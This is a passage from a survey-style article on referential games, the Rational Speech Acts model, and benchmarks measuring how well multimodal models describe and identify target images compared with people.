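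Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) found in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* that a captioner became easier, not harder, for people to understand when it learned from CLIP's choices. They froze CLIP and trained only the language part of the captioner with REINFORCE, using no human captions at this stage. In each training game, CLIP had to find the target among 100 photographs, and the reward was the log-probability it gave to the target.

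With new photographs of the same type, CLIP picked the target from 100 candidates 94.4% of the time using the retrained captioner's captions, up from 82.5% with the original captioner's (chance was 1%). People choosing from ten similar photographs found the target 47.6% of the time with the retrained captioner's captions, 42.8% with human-written ones and 36.2% with the original captioner's (chance was 10%).

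The human captions were easy to beat because they came from web pages and often described something other than the visible scene. One was "digital art selected for the #", and the original captioner had learned to produce exactly that phrase. The retrained captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Its most characteristic adjectives included "red", "green" and "denim", while the human captions' included "new", "other" and "musical".

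The retrained captions had drifted by the usual measures, since they were much less similar to the human captions of the same photographs. But on other collections, they were more similar to human captions than the original captioner's were. A change in wording can be an improvement if the original examples were poor, so a test with people is needed to distinguish improvement from drift. Such a test measures usefulness more than truth. One person identified the right cartoon character because the caption mentioned its pink nose, even though the caption wrongly called it a bird.

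### Languages shaped by people and models

A made-up language has no English to preserve, so researchers can see whose habits it comes to fit. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave pairs of Llama 3 70B language models random words such as "watopo" for combinations of a shape, a colour and a number. The models received written descriptions instead of pictures, and random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Their weights stayed fixed, but when a model named an item, the word it produced replaced the item's old word in the vocabulary list in its prompt.

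The models won about 70% of games in the first round and 75% in later ones, which was not a significant increase. Their words developed reusable parts, such as "pepi" for two objects. But the words also got longer, and in the final test only 62% of them were distinct. The language with the clearest structure mostly did not mark colour.

The researchers then passed languages through eight generations of models. The languages quickly became easier for the models to reproduce, but success did not improve and the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%. Repeated imitation favours whatever the learners find easy, and a model with the whole vocabulary in its prompt gains little from short words. These results are a reason to be cautious about remedies in which models learn only from other models.

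*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) added 15 pairs of people and 15 mixed pairs, each made up of a person and Llama 3 70B. The human pairs improved from 52% in the first round to 80% in the fourth, and 84% of their words were distinct in the final test. The mixed pairs reached 66%. Their vocabularies were more like those of the human pairs than those of the model pairs, with shorter and more varied words and a freer order of parts.

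Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. Part of the change may reflect the fact that a person supplied half of the words. Despite their more human-like vocabulary, the mixed pairs finished with lower scores than both of the other groups, although their scores were still rising when the game ended after four rounds.

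## How does a speaker choose words that rule out the wrong images?

A speaker can describe the target accurately in ordinary English and still lose the game. If all four photographs show dogs, "a dog" is true of every one, so the listener has to guess and will pick the target 25% of the time. "The dog with the red collar" is better if only one dog has a red collar, but no better if they all do. How good a description is therefore depends on the distractors, and the speaker has to consider which image a listener would pick after hearing it.

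In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. If listeners expect this, they can learn something from what the speaker chose not to say.

### Reasoning about the other player

Suppose the candidates are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". No single word picks out the blue square. But a listener who hears "blue" has some reason to choose the square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) formalized this reasoning in what is now known as the Rational Speech Acts model.

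It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only which words are true of which objects. If $T(w, o)$ is 1 when word $w$ is true of object $o$ and 0 when it isn't, the literal listener chooses $o$ with probability

$$L_0(o \mid w) = \frac{T(w, o)}{\sum_{o'} T(w, o')}.$$

The speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the target:

$$S_1(w \mid o) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(o \mid w) - c(w)]\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(o \mid w') - c(w')]\big)}.$$

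$c(w)$ is a penalty for using a word, such as the effort of saying it, and $\alpha$ is the speaker's rationality. A speaker with a high $\alpha$ nearly always picks the best word, and one with an $\alpha$ of 0 picks at random.

The pragmatic listener then works backwards from the word to the object that the speaker probably meant:

$$L_1(o \mid w) = \frac{S_1(w \mid o)\,P(o)}{\sum_{o'} S_1(w \mid o')\,P(o')}.$$

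$P(o)$ is the prior, the probability that the listener gives to each object before hearing anything.

With no cost and a rationality of 1, the speaker uses each word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of being right. That chance is 1/2 for the blue circle after "blue" and 1 after "circle", so a speaker who means the circle says "blue" 1/3 of the time. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" 1/2 of the time, since "square" is no better. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" gives the square a probability of

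$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

and the circle 0.4. Each cell in the table gives the literal listener's probability of choosing the object after the word, the speaker's probability of using the word for the object, and the pragmatic listener's probability of choosing the object.

| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2, 1/2, 0.6 | 1/2, 1/3, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
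| "square" | 1/2, 1/2, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3, 0.4 |
| "circle" | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2/3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "green" | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2/3, 1 |

A preference of 60 to 40 is weak, but it grows with the speaker's rationality, $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 4, the speaker says "blue" for the circle only one time in 17, and a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" gives the square a probability of 0.89. A perfectly rational speaker would always say "circle" for the circle and "green" for the green square. With that speaker, a literal listener would win 83% of games and a listener who expected this behaviour would win all of them, compared with 33% for random guessing.

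Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people online to bet on which word a speaker would use, or on which object a speaker meant. They estimated the prior by asking other people to bet on the meaning of an unknown word. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets about speakers and at 0.99 with the bets about listeners. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 when they excluded the cases where the model was certain.

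Those correlations are less impressive than they look for listeners. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) found that only about 17% of the original trials were like the "blue" example, where reasoning about the speaker favours the right object. In about a third of trials the word was true of only one object, and in about 40% reasoning could not help. In the paper's three experiments, the model predicted listeners' choices no better than a literal-listener model with the same prior. The paper concluded that speakers do choose informative words, but that listeners rarely take advantage of this in a single round with a stranger.

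One replication they cite is more favourable to the model than their conclusion suggests. It used a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, and only 12% of people expected the speaker to mean the green circle before hearing a known word. With that prior, a literal listener who heard "green" would choose the green circle 29% of the time, and a pragmatic listener with a rationality of 1 would choose it 38% of the time. People chose it 64% of the time. After "circle", the corresponding figures were 17%, 24% and 35%. People therefore seem to have made the pragmatic inference, though after "circle" it was too weak to overcome their expectation that the speaker meant the blue circle.

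### From four words to whole sentences

A speaker with four words can check them all, but nobody can list every English sentence. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, got around this by checking a sample. They used two neural networks, a literal speaker that writes captions and a literal listener that matches captions with scenes. Both learned from ordinary captions of single cartoon scenes, whose writers had not seen any distractors. To describe a target, the system takes three steps:

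1. The literal speaker, which sees only the target, draws 100 captions at random according to their probabilities.
2. The literal listener looks at both scenes and computes, for each caption $d$, the probability that it would choose the target.
3. The system sends the caption with the highest combined score,

$$S_0(d \mid \text{target})^{\lambda} \cdot L_0(\text{target} \mid d)^{1-\lambda}.$$

The first factor guards against strange sentences that happen to lead the listener network to the right image. Andreas and Klein set its weight $\lambda$ to only 0.02, so a caption that is a thousand times more probable under the literal speaker gains only about 15% in score, and the listener's response usually determines which caption is chosen. Even so, people rated the English of the chosen captions as highly as that of the literal speaker's own, at 4.8 out of 5.

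People then played as listeners, choosing between two scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The "contrastive" speaker in the table is an earlier type, trained to avoid captions that also fit another scene.

| Speaker | Scenes with up to four differences | Scenes with one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 64% | 53% |
| Contrastive | 69% | 58% |
| Reranked by a listener | 81% | 68% |

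The literal speaker's captions were almost useless when the scenes differed by a single object, because it had no information about which object mattered. With reranking, the system could mention a baseball bat or a snake when describing the same scene, depending on the distractor. Reranking works only if the literal speaker proposes a useful caption, and in development tests the success rate rose from 66% with one sample to 75% with ten and 83% with a hundred. Andreas and Klein also trained a network to imitate the finished descriptions without sampling. It succeeded 69% of the time, hardly better than the literal speaker's 66%. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman later separated proposing sentences from choosing one in the same way, using a frozen captioner to counter language drift.

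### Learning from how people refer

To compare a system with human speakers, researchers need many examples of people trying to be understood. In 2014, Sahar Kazemzadeh and colleagues collected such examples with an online game called ReferItGame. One player sees a photograph with an object marked and writes a description of the object. The other reads the description and tries to click on the object in an unmarked copy of the photograph. If the click is correct, both players score points and swap roles.

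The game produced two of the three standard collections, whose figures come from *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016).

| Collection | Descriptions | Objects | Average words | How people wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 142,209 | 50,000 | 3.6 | In the game, with no restrictions |
| RefCOCO+ | 141,564 | 49,856 | 3.5 | In the game, without location words |
| RefCOCOg | 85,474 | 54,822 | 8.4 | Outside the game, for others to check later |

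People playing for points wrote descriptions less than half as long as those written by people working alone for RefCOCOg. The players' task was harder, because their pictures had an average of 3.9 objects of the same type, compared with 1.6 in RefCOCOg. Listeners in the game click anywhere in the picture instead of choosing from a list, so the probability that a random click succeeds is the target's share of the picture's area, not $1/N$.

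Researchers still use these collections widely, and models score well on them as listeners. However, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) notes labelling errors, including descriptions attached to the wrong object. Ref-L4, a cleaned and extended successor, has longer descriptions. Many models have also trained on the photographs used in these tests.

*Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) controlled the difficulty more precisely. Both players see the same three colour patches in different orders, and the speaker types a message about one of them, the target. In "far" rounds, all three patches are clearly different. In "split" rounds, one distractor is similar to the target, and in "close" rounds, all three patches are similar. The dataset has 948 games and about 47,000 rounds. A listener guessing at random would be right 33% of the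 time.

| | Far | Split | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener chose correctly | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| Words per message | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Comparatives, such as "darker" | 1.7% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Superlatives, such as "bluest" | 2.2% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Messages with "not" | 2.8% | 10.0% | 12.9% |

People adapted the form of their messages as well as the length. A comparative suits a target with one similar alternative, and a superlative suits a target with two. Speakers also relied on listeners to consider what they would have said about the other patches. One speaker typed just "blue" when two of the patches were shades of blue, expecting the listener to realise that the speaker would have called the other one "teal" or "cyan".

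### Multimodal models as listeners

In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution Tasks?*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave the human messages from this game to open multimodal models from 2024 and early 2025. They also used a second human game, in which each candidate is a three-by-three grid of colours. The models received the three candidates in one image, along with everything the two people had typed, and answered "left", "middle" or "right". The table shows the accuracy of some of the models and their size in billions of weights. Chance accuracy is 33% throughout.

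| Listener | Patches: far | Patches: split | Patches: close | Grids: far | Grids: split | Grids: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.0% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 96.0% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 95.1% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 94.1% | 81.1% | 73.8% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 93.1% | 77.4% | 70.2% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 75.8% | 59.9% | 51.2% | 42.0% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
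| Janus-Pro 7B | 83.9% | 64.4% | 56.8% | 41.1% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Janus-Pro 1B | 38.1% | 35.4% | 34.8% | 33.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% |

The best model came within about three percentage points of people on the patches, but fell 26 points short on the grids. People found the grids slightly easier than the patches, so the models probably had trouble making out the grids rather than reasoning about the speaker. In one case, the speaker wrote that "the right bottom" was a bright purplish blue, meaning the bottom right corner of the grid on the left. Every model in the published comparison answered "right". The models tended to repeat whichever position word appeared in the conversation.

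Some errors on the patches look like failures of pragmatic reasoning. When a speaker wrote "orange" and the word also loosely fitted a distractor that people would more readily call red, all the LLaVA models chose wrongly. But many descriptions fit only one patch, and Junker and colleagues did not separate these from the ambiguous ones, so the overall scores don't measure pragmatic reasoning alone. Like Schober and Clark's overhearers, the models also could read the conversation but not ask questions.

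### Multimodal models as speakers

Speaking is harder to test, because researchers need people to act on what a model writes. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, collected 1,485 photographs of objects from about 50 classes. Two thirds of the photographs contain other objects of the same class as the target. People described each target three times in writing and twice aloud. The models saw the target in a red box, or received its location in another form, and had to describe it so that someone else could find it. The default instructions asked for a description that fitted only the target, and the "brief" instructions also asked for as few words as possible.

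Human listeners then saw the picture without the box. They could click on an object, say that several matched, or say that they couldn't find a match. When they had identified the target, annotators marked which words had helped. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Speaker | Target found | Several matches | Found, no similar objects | Found, similar objects present | Unhelpful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
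| People, aloud | 92.2% | 0.7% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 9% |
| People, in writing | 89.3% | 2.4% | 91.3% | 88.3% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, default | 59.8% | 24.0% | 83.3% | 48.1% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, brief | 51.7% | 31.5% | 80.7% | 37.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, brief, "think step by step" | 65.6% | 17.4% | 87.0% | 55.0% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, brief, with Grice's principles | 63.5% | 19.8% | 86.8% | 52.0% | 62% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 7B, default | 52.2% | 24.9% | 81.7% | 37.6% | 93% |
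| LLaVA 7B, brief | 30.6% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 10.4% | 42% |

The descriptions failed mainly because they were ambiguous. GPT-4o could describe an object well enough when no similar objects were nearby, but its success fell by 35 points when there were some, compared with two points for people speaking aloud. The scores would be somewhat higher in an ordinary referential game, where the listener has to guess. If each ambiguous description had left two equally good matches, guessing would have added about 12 points to GPT-4o's 59.8%, but its score would still have been far below the human level.

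The models also wrote a great deal that didn't help identify the target. They listed visual features, while people often relied on where an object was. In a follow-up with two simple shapes, the target was always smaller, lighter, squarer and further to the left. People's choice of word depended strongly on which difference was most obvious, but the choices of three LLaVA models depended much less on how large each difference was.

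Standard automatic scores did not reflect most of this. With the brief instructions, CogVLM, a model trained to connect phrases with image regions, came first or nearly first on most of these scores, but people found the target from its descriptions only 33.5% of the time. When Ma and colleagues used CogVLM as the listener, it agreed with people in only 69% of cases about whether a description identified the target.

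### When extra words help

Two of the three failures are hard to dispute, since an ambiguous description loses games and an insensitive choice of features can make the target harder to find. But people also commit the third, saying more than necessary. The directors in Brennan and Clark's 1996 experiments often kept saying "loafer" when "shoe" would have done, and people routinely say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would be enough. Extra words alone therefore do not show that a speaker is incompetent.

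Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, review evidence that people add unnecessary colour words much more often than unnecessary size words, and that they do so more in varied scenes. One earlier study found unnecessary colour words in 27–28% of descriptions of varied scenes, compared with 4–10% for more uniform scenes. Speakers never call the only banana in sight "the yellow banana", but they almost always mention the colour of a blue one.

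Degen and colleagues explain this by changing one assumption of the Rational Speech Acts model. They let a word fit an object to a degree, instead of being simply true or false of it. For example, "blue" might fit blue pins to degree 0.99 and red ones to degree 0.01, while "small", which is vaguer, might fit small pins to degree 0.8 and big ones to degree 0.2. The degree to which "small blue" fits a pin is the product of the degrees for the two words.

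| Target: a small blue pin | Shortest sufficient description | Literal listener is right | Literal listener is right after "small blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a big blue pin and a big red pin | "small" | 67% | 80% |
| With a small red pin and a big red pin | "blue" | 98.0% | 98.8% |

Adding the colour helps enough to justify an extra word in the first case, but adding the size hardly does in the second. If meanings were strictly true or false, the shorter description would already score 100% in both cases, and the extra word would only add length. On this account, redundant words help guard against misunderstanding when the listener sees or judges things a little differently.

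How much redundancy speakers use also depends on their partner. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes three experiments in which people used more redundant descriptions with a partner who did the same, whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer. In one experiment, they were also more redundant overall when they thought the partner was a computer. A human baseline can therefore change with whom people think they are addressing.

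This defence applies to only part of what the models wrote. Ma and colleagues' annotators considered fewer than 10% of human words unhelpful, but 90% of GPT-4o's under the default instructions. Asking GPT-4o to be brief reduced its share to 53%, but also made people less likely to find the target, so it must have dropped some useful words because it didn't reliably separate them from the unhelpful ones. The annotators also gave their opinions afterwards, and may have overlooked words that made the search quicker.

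Timing the search gives better evidence. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) had a computer voice read descriptions aloud while people looked for the target in a photograph and clicked on it. They compared human descriptions with those from Molmo 7B, a 2024 model, and from several versions of it that they had trained with different rewards.

| Speaker | Average words | Target found | Average time to find it |
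|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 seconds |
| Original Molmo | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 seconds |
| Shorter version | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 seconds |
| Longer version | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 seconds |
| Longest version | 24.4 | 85.0% | 11.3 seconds |

The shorter version did as well as the original with about a quarter of the words, and saved the listener three seconds. The longer version, with 18 words, succeeded considerably more often, so length was sometimes useful. The longest version added six more words and two and a half seconds but was no more accurate. Part of the difference in time arises because long descriptions take longer to read aloud. The versions also used different words, so we can't tell from this comparison which words helped.

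Deleting words from a single description would be a more direct test. If one group of people hears "the small blue pin" and another hears "the small pin", any loss of speed or accuracy in the second group shows how much "blue" helps, even though the word is logically unnecessary. One of Wright and Suhr's trained speakers described a bowl as "highlighted by a red box", but only the speaker could see the box. Removing that phrase should not make listeners slower or less accurate.

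## How well do multimodal models play when the images are new to both players?

Relying on people to write the descriptions or click on the pictures limits how many games a test can include. When models play both roles, a program can run hundreds of rounds and count the wins, so researchers have turned the referential game into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The simplest benchmarks use new images in every round, so the partners have no earlier agreements to draw on.

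### Scoring without an answer key

*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) compares games with the two usual ways of testing language models. In one, a program checks a model's answers against correct answers collected in advance. In the other, users put their own requests to two models and pick the reply they prefer, so researchers can't control the tasks. In a game, researchers set the task and score the models by the outcome. A speaker may describe a dog in any words that let the listener identify it, so nobody has to write a correct description beforehand. New items are also easy to make, because a program can draw new pictures or pick new combinations from a photo collection.

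Many tests measure seeing and speaking separately, but winning a referential game requires both, so a loss doesn't show which of the two went wrong. Some errors also go unnoticed when both players are copies of the same model. If both copies see a green shape as blue, the speaker will call it "the blue shape" and the listener will still find it.

### One round of clembench

clembench is a collection of dialogue games from the University of Potsdam. Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding*, added games with images, including a referential game with three candidates and a chance level of 33%. One round with GPT-4o in both roles went like this:

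1. A program showed the speaker three images, with the target first, and asked for an expression that would distinguish the target from the other two. The reply had to start with "Expression:" and contain nothing else.
2. The target was a bedroom. GPT-4o described it as "the room with a wooden headboard bed, floral and striped bedspread", and also mentioned a lamp.
3. The program passed this description to a second copy of GPT-4o, which saw the same images in a different order. It had to reply with "Answer:" and then "first", "second" or "third".
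4. The listener replied "second", which was correct, and the pair scored 1.

If a player breaks the format, the program stops the round. The round does not count as a loss, but it lowers the share of games that the model completed. The overall score combines the two:

$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\text{percentage of games completed} \times \text{average score on completed games}}{100}.$$

For example, the open model InternLM-XComposer-2.5 completed only 2.6% of its referential games but won 90% of those, so its combined score on this game would be 2.3. A model that always follows the format and guesses at random would score 33. The combined score therefore measures instruction-following as much as communication, and it helps to look at the two parts separately.

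The next table shows the percentage of games won by each of three models from 2023 and 2024. All three completed every referential game with images. The grids are five-by-five patterns of filled and empty cells, and each grid score is an average over six kinds of pattern. Pentomino pieces are shapes made of five squares.

| Candidates (chance 33%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, August 2024 | InternVL2 76B |
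|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, first collection | 83% | 100% | 40% |
| Photographs, second collection | 97% | 100% | 30% |
| Computer-generated solid shapes | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Grids, shown as pictures | 79% | 59% | 32% |
| The same kinds of grid, typed as characters | 91% | 88% | 61% |
| Boards of pentomino pieces | 33% | 27% | 20% |

The grids help separate a model's ability to perceive an image from its ability to communicate about it. All three models did better when the grids were given as text, so part of their trouble with the pictures must have been making out the cells. InternVL2 could play the game to some extent in text but was at chance with almost every kind of picture.

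GPT-4o's perfect scores on photographs don't show pragmatic reasoning. Hakimov and colleagues expected the speaker to look for differences between the images, but the GPT-4 models mostly wrote descriptions so detailed that only the target fitted. To test whether the speaker was taking the distractors into account, they kept the target the same and changed the distractors. The description changed, but it also changed when they only reordered the same three images, so the test was inconclusive. Detailed descriptions work well for photographs, which usually differ in many ways, but fail for pentomino boards, which hold many similar pieces and differ only slightly.

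Another clembench game, MatchIt, shows the same contrast. Each player sees one image, and the two ask each other questions to find out whether their images are identical. Both have to decide correctly, which would happen 25% of the time if they guessed. When the images were similar but not identical, GPT-4o pairs were always right about photographs and never right about pentomino boards.

These are old models, and the clembench team keeps adding newer ones to its public leaderboard. By 2025, version 1.6 of the image benchmark had grown to five games with 560 items. People have played only the text versions, and they won every referential game.

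### Ten candidates and a word limit

Carmeli and colleagues ran games with ten candidates, where lucky guesses matter less because a random guess is right 10% of the time. The table gives scores for descriptions in ordinary language, each based on 300 rounds, with a standard error of at most three percentage points. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Images | Word limit | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2-VL 72B | Pixtral 12B |
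|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1 | 78% | 67% | 70% | 9% |
| Flags | 100 | 97% | 87% | 72% | 4% |
| Solid shapes | 1 | 50% | 54% | 51% | 11% |
| Solid shapes | 100 | 95% | 84% | 63% | 14% |

A higher word limit helped GPT-4o and Llama a lot, but hardly helped Qwen with flags. Extra words help only if the speaker picks out the right details and the listener can find them in the picture. Pixtral stayed close to chance throughout. It must have some ability to play, since it won 73% of clembench's games with the first collection of photographs, where chance was 33%. It may have struggled to keep track of ten images, or the instructions may have suited it badly.

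With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o also won more games when told to invent a concise code for the flags (89%) than when it used ordinary English (79%). Some of the codes that models invented in this study were hard for outsiders to read.

### When the listener has to ask

In these games, a listener that gets a poor description can only guess. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, let the listener ask questions, and varied how much it had to find out that way. They took pictures of dogs, baskets and tangrams from earlier experiments with people, along with 536 descriptions from 48 human conversations. The listener had to find each target in turn, under four conditions:

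- In the static condition, it received a full human description and had to choose.
- In the full condition, it received the same description but could ask questions first.
- In the partial condition, it received only the least informative detail from the description and could ask for more.
- In the none condition, it received no description and could ask only questions with a yes-or-no answer.

GPT-5.4 answered the questions using the full human description and the target pictures. The yes-or-no format comes from GuessWhat?!, a game that Harm de Vries and colleagues introduced in 2017. One player knows which object in a photograph is the target, and the other asks questions, such as whether it is a person, until ready to guess. This reverses the usual roles, because the player who doesn't know the target has to decide what to say about it. David Schlangen argued in 2019 that games like GuessWhat?!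 make players take turns without giving them much of a shared purpose.

The table shows how often each listener found the target, averaged over all the pictures. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

| Listener | Static | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
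| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 69.4% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.8% | 65.3% | 54.5% | 37.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.8% | 50.5% | 44.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.6% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 21.6% |

Every model did worst when it had to ask for everything, even though it asked the most questions in that condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped 31 percentage points from the static condition, while GPT-5.5 dropped only six and ended with the higher score. Gemini asked more questions than GPT-5.5, so the number of questions can't explain the difference. Asking too few does seem to hurt, however. GPT-5.4 Mini, which asked the fewest, beat Qwen3-VL 8B by 14 points with a full description but lost to it by eight without one.

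The task is still possible with yes-or-no answers, since the largest set has 18 candidates and five well-chosen questions can separate up to 32, well within the ten-turn limit. But in the none condition the listener both starts with nothing and learns much less from each answer than in the partial condition, so some of the drop may come from the short answers. Wang and Rambow also acknowledge that their conditions can't separate the listener's ability to choose questions from its ability to combine the answers. One could test this by giving the listener a good set of questions and answers and asking it only to pick a candidate.

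Seven of the eight models scored one to four points higher when they could ask about a full description, but the questions may not account for all of that gain. In a follow-up with tangrams (chance 8%), Wang and Rambow varied how much the models reasoned before replying. At the highest setting, GPT-5.4 Mini found 31.0% of targets in the full condition and 15.5% in the static one, yet it asked almost no questions. Some other difference between the conditions, such as the instructions, must have mattered. GPT-5.5 reasons by default and GPT-5.4 does not, which may explain part of GPT-5.5's lead in the none condition.

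### How far the models are from people

People averaged about 97% on the same items in the original conversations. This is a demanding standard because Wang and Rambow kept only conversations with high scores. No human listener played under their four conditions. The next table shows how far two models fell below people on each set of pictures, in the condition where each model did best.

| Pictures | Targets | Candidates | Chance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
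|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 10 | 13 | 7.7% | 7.0 points below | 14.0 points below |
| Baskets, first set | 10 | 13 | 7.7% | Equal | 15.0 points below |
| Baskets, second set | 12 | 18 | 5.6% | 8.3 points below | 18.5 points below |
| Tangrams | 12 | 12 | 8.3% | 6.0 points below | 40.5 points below |

Gemini tied with people only once, in the partial condition. The paper's text places the tie on the second set of baskets, but its tables consistently place it on the first, where people scored 100%, so Gemini must have found every basket in that set. With the full description and no questions, it found 91%.

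One possible reason a model does better with less information at the start is that a vague opening pushes the listener to ask questions, whereas a full description can seem sufficient when it isn't. A listener that asks more also gets more of its information from GPT-5.4 and less from the human speaker.

The models generally found more targets when Wang and Rambow replaced the human descriptions with ones written by GPT-5.4. Wang and Rambow conclude that human descriptions are a distinct challenge for models. But GPT-5.4 also had instructions to write descriptions that would work on their own, while the people had been talking to a partner who could reply. Testing whether models simply understand other models better would require giving both kinds of description to human listeners, as Dessì and colleagues did with captions in 2022.

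The choice of pictures also matters. When the 12 candidates were photographs of one person's face with different expressions, GPT-5.4 found 53.7% of targets from a description alone and 52.3% when it had to get all its information by asking questions (chance is 8%). Perhaps the two scores were close because expressions such as anger are easy to ask about, but on the same faces GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 44.9% with a description to 16.2% with questions.

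A listener that can ask questions also needs to know when it has enough information. Each model gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every choice. Wang and Rambow sorted the choices into ten groups by confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{10} \frac{|B_\ell|}{N}\,\big|\operatorname{acc}(B_\ell) - \operatorname{conf}(B_\ell)\big|.$$

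Here $B_\ell$ is one group of choices and $N$ is the total number of choices. If a model gives every choice a confidence of 90 and gets 60% right, the error is 30 points. The models were usually overconfident, especially in the partial and none conditions. They lowered their confidence when they had less information, but not by enough. The error rose as accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.96), as one would expect if weak models are nearly as confident as strong ones.

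Listeners could also change an earlier choice, but did so only 49 times. They corrected a mistake in 26 cases, replaced one wrong answer with another in 18, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in five. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 17 of the changes, and 13 of them corrected a mistake. GPT-5.4 made six changes, none of which corrected a mistake, and its confidence rose by 11 points on average.

### Ambiguity, redrawing and deliberate vagueness

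A listener has to notice that more than one thing fits a description before it can ask a useful question. Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Resolving* with 480 Japanese instructions to a household robot, each paired with a photograph from the robot's viewpoint. Some instructions were ambiguous because of the scene, such as "pass me the mug" when there were two mugs. Others were ambiguous because of the wording, such as "put it on the table" or just "pass", since Japanese speakers often leave out the object.

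Qwen3-VL 8B detected 97% of the ambiguous pronouns and all of the missing objects. But it detected the problem in only 33% of cases with several objects of the same kind, and in 55% of cases where several objects shared the property mentioned. It correctly classified 94% of the clear instructions as clear. Referential games typically use scenes with several matching objects, so a listener with this weakness would often guess when it needed clarification.

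Cecchinato and colleagues also had the model draw a box around the intended object, with and without the conversation leading up to the instruction. A box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the right one, so there is no fixed chance level.

| Source of the ambiguity | Correct without the conversation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 24% | 85% |
| Pronoun | 21% | 64% |
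| Several objects with the same property | 53% | 67% |
| Several objects of the same kind | 55% | 62% |

The conversation helped the model much more when the wording was ambiguous than when the scene was. This is partly because, in an ambiguous scene, "the mug" already narrows the choice to two mugs, so the model started from a higher score. A quarter of the ambiguous instructions also came with conversations that didn't resolve the ambiguity, so even a perfect listener would sometimes have had to guess. But the gains did depend on what the speakers had said. When the researchers substituted irrelevant conversations, the model did about as badly on ambiguous instructions as with no conversation. Unlike Wang and Rambow's listeners, the model could only read the conversation, not ask questions.

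*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative game in which a describer sees a target picture and an image generator tries to draw it from the description. The drawing makes misunderstandings visible, and the describer can send corrections for up to ten turns. Because there are no distractor images to rule out, the describer can't succeed by naming just one distinctive detail.

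Hakimov and colleagues used 140 targets, including photographs, charts and geometry diagrams. Model judges rated the final drawings from 0 (completely different) to 10 (indistinguishable). Drawings scored about one point higher when GPT-5.2 described the targets than when Qwen3-VL 30B did, whichever generator drew them. Qwen mostly stopped after one turn and wrote mainly about colour and shape, while GPT-5.2 also corrected numbers, labels and positions. Whether the corrections helped depended on the generator. Google's Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana usually improved its drawings over the turns, but the last drawing by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 was worse than its first in about a third of its games with GPT-5.2.

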